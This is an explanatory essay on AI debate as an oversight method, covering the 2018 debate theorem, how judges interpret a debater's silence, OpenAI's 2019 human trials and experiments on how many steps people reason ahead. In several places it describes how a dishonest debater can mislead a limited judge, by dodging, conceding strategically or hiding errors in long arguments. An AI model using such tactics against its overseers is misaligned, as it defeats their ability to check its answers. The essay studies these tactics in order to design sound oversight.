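# AI debate as oversight when judges reason only a few steps ahead

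## What does debate promise, and where does backward induction come in?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and proved that a judge with limited computing power could in principle settle extremely hard questions this way. The proof holds when both debaters play perfectly. Finding perfect play requires reasoning from the last statement of the debate back to the first, which game theorists call backward induction.

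### Why a judge needs help

To train an AI system, developers need a way to tell good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and people can label photographs. But some tasks, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are too big for a single person to do or even to follow well enough to grade. Developers could judge economic policy by growth several years later, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that late. They could instead use a quick proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard for that proxy may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

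Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning.

Irving and colleagues introduce debate through a series of increasingly hard cases. Sometimes a person can show the system what to do. Sometimes a person cannot do the task but can recognise when it has been done, as with a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be mistaken in a way the person cannot see, and then somebody has to point out that mistake. Debate lets this exchange continue until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to decide.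 OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the idea, compares this to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not have produced the testimony, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question, q.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
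3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like rewarding whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters learn by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer, since the later statements were meant to shape what the system answers.

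The last rule makes the game zero-sum, which gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. The judge depends on this, because two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent pair of lies. Giving both debaters an extra reward when both are honest would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has. The rules don't assign anyone a lie to defend, so both debaters may argue for the truth. Experimenters usually do assign sides, so that they can measure how often the honest debater (the one defending the correct answer) beats the dishonest one.

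All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

### Alaska, Bali and the last word

Their running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. The judge starts to favour Bob's answer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Suppose the debate stops after these three moves.

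Backward induction solves such a game from its last move to its first, assuming the best choice at each later move. The last move is Alice's final statement. If Bob has said Bali, the judge picks her if she raises the passport, and she loses if she says something weaker, so she raises it. Bob would like to say Bali, but he can predict her reply and see that he would lose. If he has no better destination to offer, he has no winning move, so Alice can safely open with Alaska.

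If the debate allows a fourth move, Bob can reply that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice would have no answer to that, the passport objection fails, Bob wins with Bali, and Alice should have opened with Bali herself. The best first move has changed from Alaska to Bali only because the debate is one statement longer.

This is why Irving and colleagues do not let the debate end when the judge feels sure. After the second move the judge may feel sure of Bali, and after the third just as sure of Alaska. The debate ends when a debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. (The judge then has to read something into that resignation, an inference from silence that the next section takes up.)

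The same example shows why a debate can be short. All its possible courses form a tree, with a branch for every statement a debater might make and a leaf for every finished debate. With ten possible statements at each of ten moves, the tree has ten billion leaves, but the judge reads only one path of ten statements. In the vacation debate, the debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing Bali's beaches, Alaska's summer temperatures and the case for Hawaii. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no…Hawaii!", she should have lost, because changing her answer would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were best, though how much depends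 on how strong the players are.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When players move in turn and see every earlier move, backward induction always finds one. Irving and colleagues prefer the term "Nash equilibrium" to "optimal play" partly because they also consider versions of debate in which the debaters speak simultaneously, so there is no last mover from which to start backward induction. They hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game, both sides try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

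Level-k reasoning is a model of people who stop thinking earlier than backward induction requires. A level-0 player does not think strategically at all. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. In the vacation debate, a level-0 Alice names a place she likes, a level-1 Bob names whatever beats it, and a level-2 Alice picks an opening that a level-1 Bob cannot beat. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) applies this model to language models, matching them with opponents from level 0 to level 9, so that correct play always requires reasoning one level above the opponent. Backward induction counts the remaining moves, while level-k reasoning counts layers of belief about the other player. In a debate where players take turns, the two counts tend to increase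 together because every second remaining move belongs to the opponent.

### How far perfect play could reach

For a formal result, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. The number of steps H takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as practical, whereas an algorithm whose running time doubles with every added input symbol soon takes too long to run.

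Three classes of yes-or-no question matter here. P contains the questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself. NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that such an algorithm can check, even if finding the proof is hard. A very large sudoku, for example, may take impractically long to solve, but a completed grid is quick to check. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it can run for exponentially many steps. Each class contains the one before. Most theorists suspect that each is strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

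A judge working alone computes H(q) and can answer questions in P. If Alice can make one statement, x₀, in favour of "yes", the right answer is yes if some x₀ makes H accept, written ∃x₀ H(q, x₀). Questions of this form make up NP, and Alice's statement serves as the proof. If Bob can then reply with a statement, x₁, in favour of "no", the formula becomes ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁), which means that Alice has a statement that makes H accept whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds a quantifier (∃ for Alice, ∀ for Bob) and moves the debate one level up the polynomial hierarchy.

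| Statements | Formula | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x₀ H(q, x₀) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ H(q, x₀, x₁) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The last row is the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play gives the right answer in a debate with polynomially many statements.

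We can find out whether one of these formulas is true by backward induction, starting with the innermost quantifier, which is the last statement, and working outwards. The formula is true exactly when Alice wins under optimal play. For example, suppose each statement is a single bit, and H accepts when Alice's bit is at least as large as Bob's. Alice can say 1 and win whatever Bob says, so the formula is true. If H instead accepts only when the bits match, Bob can wait for Alice's bit and say the opposite, so the formula is false.

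The last step is to show that every PSPACE problem can be put in this form, and Irving and colleagues take the proof from a textbook. A computer with s bits of memory can be in roughly 2ˢ states, so if it ever finishes, it finishes within about that many steps. Alice claims that it ends in "yes" and states what the memory holds at the halfway point. Bob picks one of the two halves to dispute. Alice states the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after about s rounds the dispute is down to a single step of the computation, which H can check. If Alice's original claim is true, she can state the true midpoint every round, so both halves are always correct. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she states, and Bob picks a false half each time.

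PSPACE is also an upper limit for debates of polynomial length. A computer can work through the whole debate tree by backward induction while storing only the path it is currently on, although this takes a great deal of time.

### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Checking whether one number is prime takes polynomial time, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check, and the best algorithm they cite needs around 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 100, that is about a million billion steps.

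In the debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half's count must be wrong too. Bob says which. Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime.

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims there are seven. She says that four are below 8, which is true, so she must claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice says there is one prime from 8 to 11, which is also true, so she must claim two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes that range. She says there is one prime in 12 and 13, which leaves one for 14 and 15. Bob disputes that pair. Alice can concede that 14 is not prime, but then she has to maintain that 15 is, and the judge finds that it is three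 times five. At any stage she could have put the extra prime in the other half, and Bob would have disputed that half instead. Had she started with the true total of six, her count for every half would have been right, and Bob would have had no error to dispute.

With numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ the same debate takes a hundred halvings. The judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number.

Bob needs little foresight in this debate. He wins if he always picks a half with a false count, so he never has to imagine what Alice will say three rounds later. But he does need to know the true count for every half that comes up, which takes an enormous amount of work with 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The halving moves nearly all of the work from the judge to the debaters.

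In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) reduce the judge's work further. They find that the number of bits of the debate and its input that a judge has to look at need only grow with the logarithm of the input's length. One debater writes out the whole checking procedure step by step, and the other points to a single alleged error. The judge looks only at that spot, even though the debate may be very long. For a function that a circuit of a million logic gates can compute, their bound is 23 bits.

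### The link with amplification

Irving and colleagues came upon debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues. In amplification, a person breaks a question that is too hard into subquestions, asks copies of the current model to answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies can help with slightly harder questions in the next round. Both methods work down a tree from a hard question to easy ones, and they correspond to two standard definitions of PSPACE, debate to the one based on games of polynomial length and amplification to the one based on recursion of polynomial depth. Amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of the model, whereas in debate a debater with a position to defend answers it. Debate can also be shallower. If the judge can compare two vacation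 destinations at a time, two statements are enough to find the best one, because the second debater will name a better place than the first if there is one. Amplification needs rounds of pairwise comparison, about ten for a thousand destinations. However, amplification gives the model feedback at each step, while debate gives only a verdict on the whole exchange.

### What the theorem takes for granted

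The theorem assumes debaters that have unlimited computing power and always make their best move. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of a debate requires that the honest side be able to force the correct outcome against any strategy the other side might use. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could do this only because he knew every count. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identify the weak point of the original framework as its reliance on an honest debater that can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the related objection that debate presupposes two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that developers may not have such a pair. Self-play helps make the debaters equally able, since both can be copies of one network, but it doesn't guarantee that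 either copy will find the winning argument.

The halving trick also has a narrower limit, because it works only for computations in which every step follows strictly from the one before. If chance enters at each step, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable, and Bob has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left that problem open in 2018, and the protocols in the 2023 paper can handle randomness.

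Irving and colleagues describe the judges in their model as "limited but free of error". This assumption is easy to overlook because the theorem defines the correct answer through the judge, H: the answer is yes exactly when the formula built on H is true. If H sometimes accepted the wrong leaf, it would therefore count as a correct judge of a different question rather than a mistaken judge of this one. Human judges, however, can misread a finished debate or cling to what they believed beforehand. When OpenAI announced the idea, it said that people might turn out to be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts.

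A correct verdict may not be enough either. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater who must win with true statements can still choose which ones to make and how to frame them, which leaves room to influence the judge on matters other than the question under debate.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude that a practical system could be limited by its own capacity and its developers' ability to train it, rather than by the judge's feedback. They also concede that no practical system will play optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave when their play is close to optimal. They hope such debaters would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but not intending to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

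## Who has to look ahead, the debaters or the judge?

Debaters look ahead when they choose what to say, because a statement's value depends on how well it is likely to hold up against later replies. If a debate ends before it reaches something the judge can check, the judge also has to look ahead to work out why a debater stopped arguing.

A debate can involve three tasks. The debaters search the debate tree for a winning argument. The judge checks a leaf of the tree, which means deciding a finished debate. The judge may also infer from silence that an unchallenged claim would have survived a challenge.

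The 2018 theorem needs only search and checking. Its judge is an algorithm that runs on a complete debate, so it never has to interpret a debater's decision to stop. The theorem holds even if the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time, as in the 100-statement debate that Irving and colleagues imagine, though they say that people who judged this way might make more mistakes.

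### Adding eight numbers

Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, a thread on a discussion site for alignment researchers, considers a judge who can add only two numbers but has to rule on the sum of a long list. In his mock debate, one debater says the sum is 92 and the other says 91. Here is a list that fits those totals:

14, 9, 11, 16, 7, 13, 12, 9

The true sum is 91. Alice, the dishonest debater, speaks first and says 92. Bob, the honest debater, says 91. A real judge could add these numbers pair by pair in a minute, so suppose that this one has time to look at only one pair from the list, as would be the case if the list had millions of entries. The debate has three rounds:

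1. Alice splits her total into 50 for the first four numbers and 42 for the last four. Bob accepts the 50 but says that the last four make 41.
2. Alice splits 42 into 20 for 7 and 13, and 22 for 12 and 9. Bob accepts the 20 but says that the last pair makes 21.
3. The judge adds 12 and 9, gets 21, and declares Bob the winner.

The judge doesn't need to know whether the first four numbers make 50, or why Bob accepted that figure. Under the rules, whoever loses the dispute over the last pair loses the debate. This is fair because, as in the prime-counting debate, an honest debater can always steer the debate towards an error. The designer of the rules had to work through that argument, but the judge can apply the rules without following it.

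### When the debate stops early

Now suppose that Alice may leave an objection unanswered. Bob says that the last pair makes 21, and Alice doesn't insist on 22. The debate ends one round early, so the judge never looks at 12 and 9. Alice has said that 50 and 42 make 92, and that 20 and 22 make 42. Bob has said that 50 and 41 make 91, and that 20 and 21 make 41. All four additions are correct, so the only evidence against Alice is that she let Bob's objection stand.

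How the judge interprets this depends on their inference depth, which is the number of nested inferences from silence they apply. A judge of depth 0 counts only what they have checked. They haven't checked the pair, so they have to guess or side with whichever debater seems more trustworthy. A judge of depth 1 reasons that if Alice had believed her figure of 22, she would have insisted on it and let the judge add the pair. She didn't, so the judge concludes that 21 is probably right and declares Bob the winner.

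Alice could also stop a round sooner, when Bob says that the last four numbers add up to 41. The judge of depth 1 asks what would have happened if she had insisted on 42. She would have offered two more totals, 20 and 22, and the judge would still have had no numbers from the list to add. A judge of depth 2 can reason one step further. Bob would have objected to the 22, the judge would have added the two numbers it was meant to total, and Alice would have lost. She probably foresaw this and kept quiet. If she stops at the very beginning, when Bob says that the total is 91, the judge needs a third inference.

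| Where the debate ends | Rounds left unplayed | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge adds 12 and 9 | 0 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Alice lets "the last pair makes 21" stand | 1 | Guess | 91 | 91 |
| Alice lets "the last four make 41" stand | 2 | Guess | Guess | 91 |
| Alice lets "the total is 91" stand | 3 | Guess | Guess | Guess |

This affects how Alice plays. If she goes through all three rounds, she is certain to lose. If the judge has depth 0, she does better by stopping before the last round, because a guess may go her way. Against a judge of depth 1 she should stop one round sooner. (A later section looks at how many such steps people take without help.)

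A designer could close this gap with a rule that a debater who leaves an objection unanswered loses. That would work for sums, where one wrong part makes the total wrong. But in an ordinary argument, a debater may leave an objection unanswered because it is true but unimportant, and then the judge has to decide how much the lack of an answer matters.

Irving and colleagues built a game for human players in which the judge draws a short inference from a debater's silence. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel during the game. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right. Alice can therefore make many believable claims about colours without revealing any pixels. Irving and colleagues played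 the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie when the debaters knew how to play, but they left formal experiments to others. The judge needs only depth 1, because a debater can reveal any disputed pixel in one step.

They also consider debates that are too short to reach anything the judge can check, and suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it. Suppose the question is who wins a very long game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice can claim that 100 moves won't settle it. The debaters then play the game. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled, and if Alice holds out, she has shown that it couldn't. With the eight numbers and only two rounds, either debater could truthfully say that the debate was too short. But debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to plead ignorance. Developers would notice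 that, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't show it.

### What OpenAI told its judges in 2019

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which the debaters and judges were all people. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Most of the questions were physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

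In the early debates, participants exchanged text with little structure. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the subject. The debates didn't work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

Barnes and colleagues then adopted rules that resemble the debate over the eight numbers. In each round, both debaters make a short argument of two to four claims and raise objections to the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they have received. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends when it reaches the maximum number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain, and the judge's verdict on the last round decides the whole debate. (The rules also let debaters question earlier versions of each other, which a later section covers.)

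If a debate ended with rounds to spare, the judges were instructed to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued over it. They were also to assume that the other claims had no obvious objections they would probably have accepted, and that one of the debaters was honest. A judge could therefore treat a claim as true if both debaters agreed on it, and strong evidence that a debater had lied was enough to decide against them.

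These instructions give the judge the conclusion of an inference from silence without the reasoning. In the eight-number example, a judge of depth 0 who followed them would decide for Bob if Alice conceded that the last pair made 21. The judge would also decide for Bob if she conceded earlier that the last four made 41, but couldn't explain that decision.

This conclusion may be wrong, and Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that their instructions did not describe how a judge should update. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection that has a better chance of succeeding. Suppose the dishonest debater raises one that would succeed 15% of the time if the debaters argued it out. The honest debater can challenge it and win the debate 85% of the time. But if the objection is minor, conceding it might leave them with an 88% chance of winning, so they concede.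 The judge, following the instructions, now believes that the objection was probably valid, although they would have rejected it 85% of the time if the debaters had argued it out.

Replacing the instructions with correct ones isn't easy, because a concession's meaning depends on when debaters choose to concede, which in turn depends on how they expect the judge to interpret it. Barnes and colleagues left this problem open.

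The assumption that one debater is honest has a better defence. If judges prefer the honest debater more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, honesty is the best strategy, and it doesn't matter what judges do when both debaters lie. But both debaters may well lie during training, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty then gives them little reason to become slightly more honest.

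*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a protocol that leaves more to the judge. It has no explicit tree, and the judge weighs the entire transcript instead of a single point of dispute. The developers train the judge alongside the debaters and expect it to learn which norms of argument lead to accurate verdicts. Anthropic expected this to make debate less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and perhaps others impossible. The protocol has no rule for what an unanswered objection means, so the judge would have to learn this from experience.

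### Should judges simply say what they believe?

The simplest instruction for a judge is to pick the debater who is more likely to be right. Demski argues that this would train debaters poorly. In his view, a judging rule has to make honesty the best strategy for skilled debaters and help unskilled debaters improve, and people have to be able to follow it in both cases.

Early in training, neither debater is reliable. Suppose Bob claims that a sum is 91 and splits it into 50 and 41. The judge has no reason to believe either number, or to believe Alice if she objects to one of them. Splitting the sum gains Bob nothing, so he has no reason to learn to do it. Even if he catches Alice in a lie, that shows only that she is unreliable, so an honest judge might still be undecided about whether the sum is 91.

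Demski expects the opposite problem late in training. He assumes that the debaters choose their own answers and that the second must choose a different answer from the first. A skilled first speaker takes the true answer, which leaves the second speaker with a false one. The judge comes to expect this, so it believes the first speaker and discounts objections from the second. The first speaker can then win without supporting its answer. In Demski's mock debate, the winning first speaker says that the sum is 92 but refuses to break it down, because more detail would only give the opponent something to attack and the judge trusts first speakers anyway. Demski allows that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

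He also considered a rule that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. This rule doesn't get Alice to explain her total either, because she risks less by saying less. Treating every unrefuted statement as true has another drawback, since it favours whoever speaks last.

Christiano replied with a rule that works by induction on the number of rounds left. If no rounds remain, the judge gives their best guess. If N rounds remain and nobody has challenged anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended, in a debate of N rounds, every statement they made.

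Suppose Alice doesn't challenge Bob's total of 91 when three rounds are left. A challenge could have led all the way to 12 and 9, so her silence is good evidence for 91. With only one round left, a challenge would have got no further than Bob's statement that 91 is 50 plus 41. Alice could have defended 92 equally well for one round by saying that it is 50 plus 42, so her silence is almost no evidence for 91. If no rounds remain, the judge shouldn't believe 92 just because 50 and 42 add up to it. Christiano says an argument passes at that point only if both its premises and the step from them to the conclusion are self-evident to the judge. Otherwise the judge should remain uncertain.

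Under this rule, a debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the justification. Bob therefore gains by breaking his total into parts, and Alice then has to justify her own answer or challenge his breakdown. Bob also has to choose parts he could defend in the time remaining.

Christiano described what to infer when two conflicting answers both survive N rounds as "basically the open research question". The assumption in his rule is false at the start of training, and even at the end of training, the judge can conclude only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. In practice, OpenAI's judges were told to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. The debater whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the available rounds usually won, and Christiano didn't think a more precise rule was urgent.

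Vanessa Kosoy, who also answered Demski, thought judges should give their honest opinion after all. To help debaters early in training, developers could start them on records of human debates or give them other information about how people judge. For the problem late in training, Kosoy would assign one debater to argue for "yes" and the other for "no", so the judge can't tell in advance which has the true answer.

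Demski agreed that assigned sides would greatly reduce his objections. But the debaters would no longer choose what to argue for, so the hope would be that one of them can expose the other's false claims, rather than that they learn to choose the truth. He also relayed a concern that few important questions have a clear yes or no answer, and that debaters may end up arguing about what the question means.

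Assigned sides would stop the judge from favouring Alice because she speaks first. But they wouldn't help a judge of depth 0 if Alice stopped before the last pair, because the judge would still have no evidence for 91 over 92. Kosoy's proposal is best suited to debates that reach something the judge can verify. Kosoy thought debate would be useful even if restricted to answers that an AI system can fully explain to a person, because the system might find them much faster than people could.

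### When can a judge trust a concession?

The discussion continued under a later post by Demski, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer a hard question by dividing it into easier ones. Rohin Shah distinguished two versions. In the strong version, a person has to be able to find a suitable division. In the weak version, one only has to exist, and a person has to be able to check each piece. Amplification relies on the strong version because a person does the dividing, while debate can manage with the weak version because the debaters do it. Shah pointed out that relying on the weak version requires less of people but more of the AI systems.

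Shah then argued that the honest debater should win. Suppose the honest debater speaks first and gives the correct answer together with the answers to its subquestions. The opponent must dispute one of those answers or concede. Each dispute takes the debate one level down the tree. If the tree is finite and the debate is long enough, the debaters eventually reach a claim that the judge can check, and the judge finds that the honest debater is right. The honest debater therefore wins every time and has no reason to change strategy. Shah concluded that honesty is the only equilibrium if every line of argument ends before the debate does.

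If the opponent concedes halfway down the tree, the judge must assume that the debaters are playing optimally. Shah represented this assumption in his version of the tree with an extra question, "What is the best objection to this claim?", and the answer "None", which the judge accepts on faith. Demski asked how a person could verify that answer, because working out optimal play can take an enormous amount of computation. He later accepted that someone with fully trained debaters can find out, since such a debater would raise a winning objection if there were one. How far a judge can trust a concession therefore depends on how well the debaters search for objections.

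Shah acknowledged that debates of limited length are "murkier". His argument covers every question only if each one has a tree with no more levels than the debate has rounds, and he presumed that some do not.

Demski also objected that a dishonest debater may refuse to engage with the honest debater's argument. Suppose Bob says that 91 is 50 plus 41. Instead of saying which part is wrong, Alice presents a long calculation that comes to 92 and demands that Bob find the mistake in it. If the calculation is long enough, the debate ends before he can. Shah preferred rules that require each debater to attack the other's argument, and thought the 2019 rules did this. Demski replied that under those rules a dishonest debater could still steer the debate towards their own argument. Shah then suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would at most double the work.

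Shah argued that if every argument, true or false, has some reply that would convince the judge, no way of scoring the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game would distinguish a true argument from a false one. Demski still hoped that misleading replies would be harder to find than honest ones. He recognised that this depended on how training went, since debaters in a true equilibrium would already know all the misleading replies.

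### Lies that take one step to refute, and lies that take many

In the same discussion, Demski distinguished claims that an opponent can refute in one step from claims that take a long exchange to refute. Suppose a debater proposes a delivery route and says that it visits every town in less than 500 miles. The opponent can refute this by pointing to one town that the route misses or one distance that is wrong. But when Alice says that the eight numbers make 92, Bob can't refute her by replying that the last four make 41, because the judge can't check that either. His reply only starts a longer argument.

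Demski expected debaters to learn honesty more easily about one-step claims. He assumed that honest refutations are somewhat easier to find than misleading ones. Debaters who open with false one-step claims then tend to lose, so they begin to open with true ones. The same pressure then applies to the replies, and later to the replies to those. At each stage, a debater needs to anticipate only the opponent's next reply.

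Long refutations are harder to learn because they work only if the debaters already play the rest of the exchange well. If they don't, Alice can get away with claiming 92, and a judge who knows this has no good reason to trust an unchallenged total. Without that trust, the debaters have little reason to learn the long refutation. Demski thought this was why judges had to be told to assume that one debater was honest. Without that instruction, he expected debaters to make subtle arguments that pushed their inconsistencies further and further out of reach.

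A judge of depth 1 would produce this pattern with the eight numbers. If Alice says that 12 and 9 make 22 and doesn't answer Bob's objection, the judge decides against her. If she says that the total is 92 and doesn't answer his objection, the judge has to guess, and Alice sometimes wins. Over many debates, she would learn to state pairs correctly but keep lying about totals. A longer list would give her more room to lie. With about a million numbers, it takes 20 rounds to get from the total to a pair that the judge can add, so a judge would need depth 20 to draw the right conclusion when Alice doesn't answer Bob's first objection.

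Demski suggested extending the judge's reach in stages. Developers first use an unaided judge to train debaters to be honest about claims that take one step to refute. They then freeze that system and let the judge consult it while they train the next version. If the frozen system is reliable about pairs, the judge can ask it for the sum of 7 and 13 and the sum of 12 and 9, add the answers and get 41. That one step refutes Alice's claim that the last four numbers make 42. After another round of training, the judge can do the same with all eight numbers. The judge never needs more than depth 1, but each stage works only if the previous stage's frozen system is trustworthy. Demski didn't claim to know a training procedure that would achieve even the first stage.

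## How many steps of strategic reasoning do people take?

In laboratory games, people usually take one or two steps of strategic reasoning when they first meet a problem. A judge would need about 20 steps to interpret an early concession about the sum of a million numbers. But most of these experiments study players, whereas a judge watches a game and draws conclusions from it. The evidence closest to a judge's position comes from experiments in which one participant must work out why another has kept quiet.

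### Guessing half the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to each choose a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The person closest to p times the group's average won 20 German marks, about $13, and the others won nothing. The value of p was 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3, depending on the session. Each group played four rounds and saw everyone's numbers after each round.

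Suppose p is 1/2. People who choose without thinking about the others will average about 50. Someone who expects this chooses 25, someone who expects everyone else to choose 25 chooses 12.5, and each further step halves the number. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero.

In the first round, nobody chose zero when p was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% chose a number below 10. With p at 1/2, the average was about 27 and the median was 17. Nagel marked an interval around the number each step of reasoning leads to. For both values of p, almost half the choices fell in the intervals for one and two steps. Across sessions, only 6% to 10% of people went three or more steps. The numbers people chose rose with p, averaging about 60 when p was 4/3, so people weren't choosing at random.

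The choices don't show how far people *could* have reasoned. With an average of 27, the best choice was about 13.5, close to what two steps of reasoning would give. A game theorist who worked out the equilibrium and chose zero would have won nothing. People who stopped after two steps may have been unable to continue, or they may have expected the others to stop sooner. Judges face a similar problem. If Alice concedes three rounds before the end, her concession is good evidence against her only if she looked three rounds ahead, so a judge who overestimates her foresight can also go wrong.

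People chose lower numbers in later rounds, but Nagel found no sign that they were taking more steps of reasoning. When she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common number of steps was still two. Her simpler explanation was that people moved their choices in whichever direction would have served them better in the last round. A group can therefore move towards equilibrium without any member working out what it is.

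Experiments with other games give similar estimates. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, whose 1994 experiments Nagel summarises, found that people used one or two steps of reasoning or played a Nash equilibrium strategy. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, changes one assumption of level-k reasoning. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1, but a two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy expects a mixture of people who take no steps and people who take one. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of 1.5 steps fitted the data from many games. Under the Poisson distribution they assumed, that average means about four in five people take two steps or fewer.

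### When players take turns

Players in guessing games choose simultaneously, so they have to predict what the others will do. Players who take turns can use backward induction instead, and the best-known test of whether they do is the centipede game. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiments, two players faced two piles of money, initially 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player could either pass or end the game by taking the larger pile and leaving the smaller one to the other player. Each pass doubled both piles and gave the other player the next turn.

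Whoever moves last gets more by taking the larger pile than by passing. The player before them can predict this and should take the larger pile first. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so by backward induction the first player should take the 40 cents immediately. But after two passes, the first player could take $1.60 and leave 40 cents, which would give both players four times as much as they'd get if the first player took the money immediately. McKelvey and Palfrey's players took the money on the first move in only 37 of 662 games. Nagel notes that play also stayed far from the equilibrium as people gained experience.

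People may pass because they don't look ahead, but they may also like the idea of a stranger earning more or hope that the other player will pass too. Even a selfish player who can do backward induction perfectly may pass if the other player seems likely to.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players, who are practised at looking ahead, play the centipede game. Of these players, 69% stopped the game immediately, including every Grandmaster. In a laboratory, students systematically departed from the equilibrium when they played each other, but the backward-induction outcome, stopping immediately, was ten times as common when they played against chess players. Since both groups of students came from the same population, an inability to reason backwards can't explain the whole difference. The students who faced chess players probably expected less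 cooperation from them, or cared less about leaving them money.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, got the opposite result with world-class chess players, who behaved like students in the centipede game and almost never played the equilibrium. Many of the same players did work backwards correctly in games called Race to 100, but how they played the centipede game was not systematically related to how well they did in the race. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the centipede game is a poor test of backward induction. That also seems to me the right way to read the conflict between the two studies, because whether a chess player stops at once can depend on what they think of the other player.

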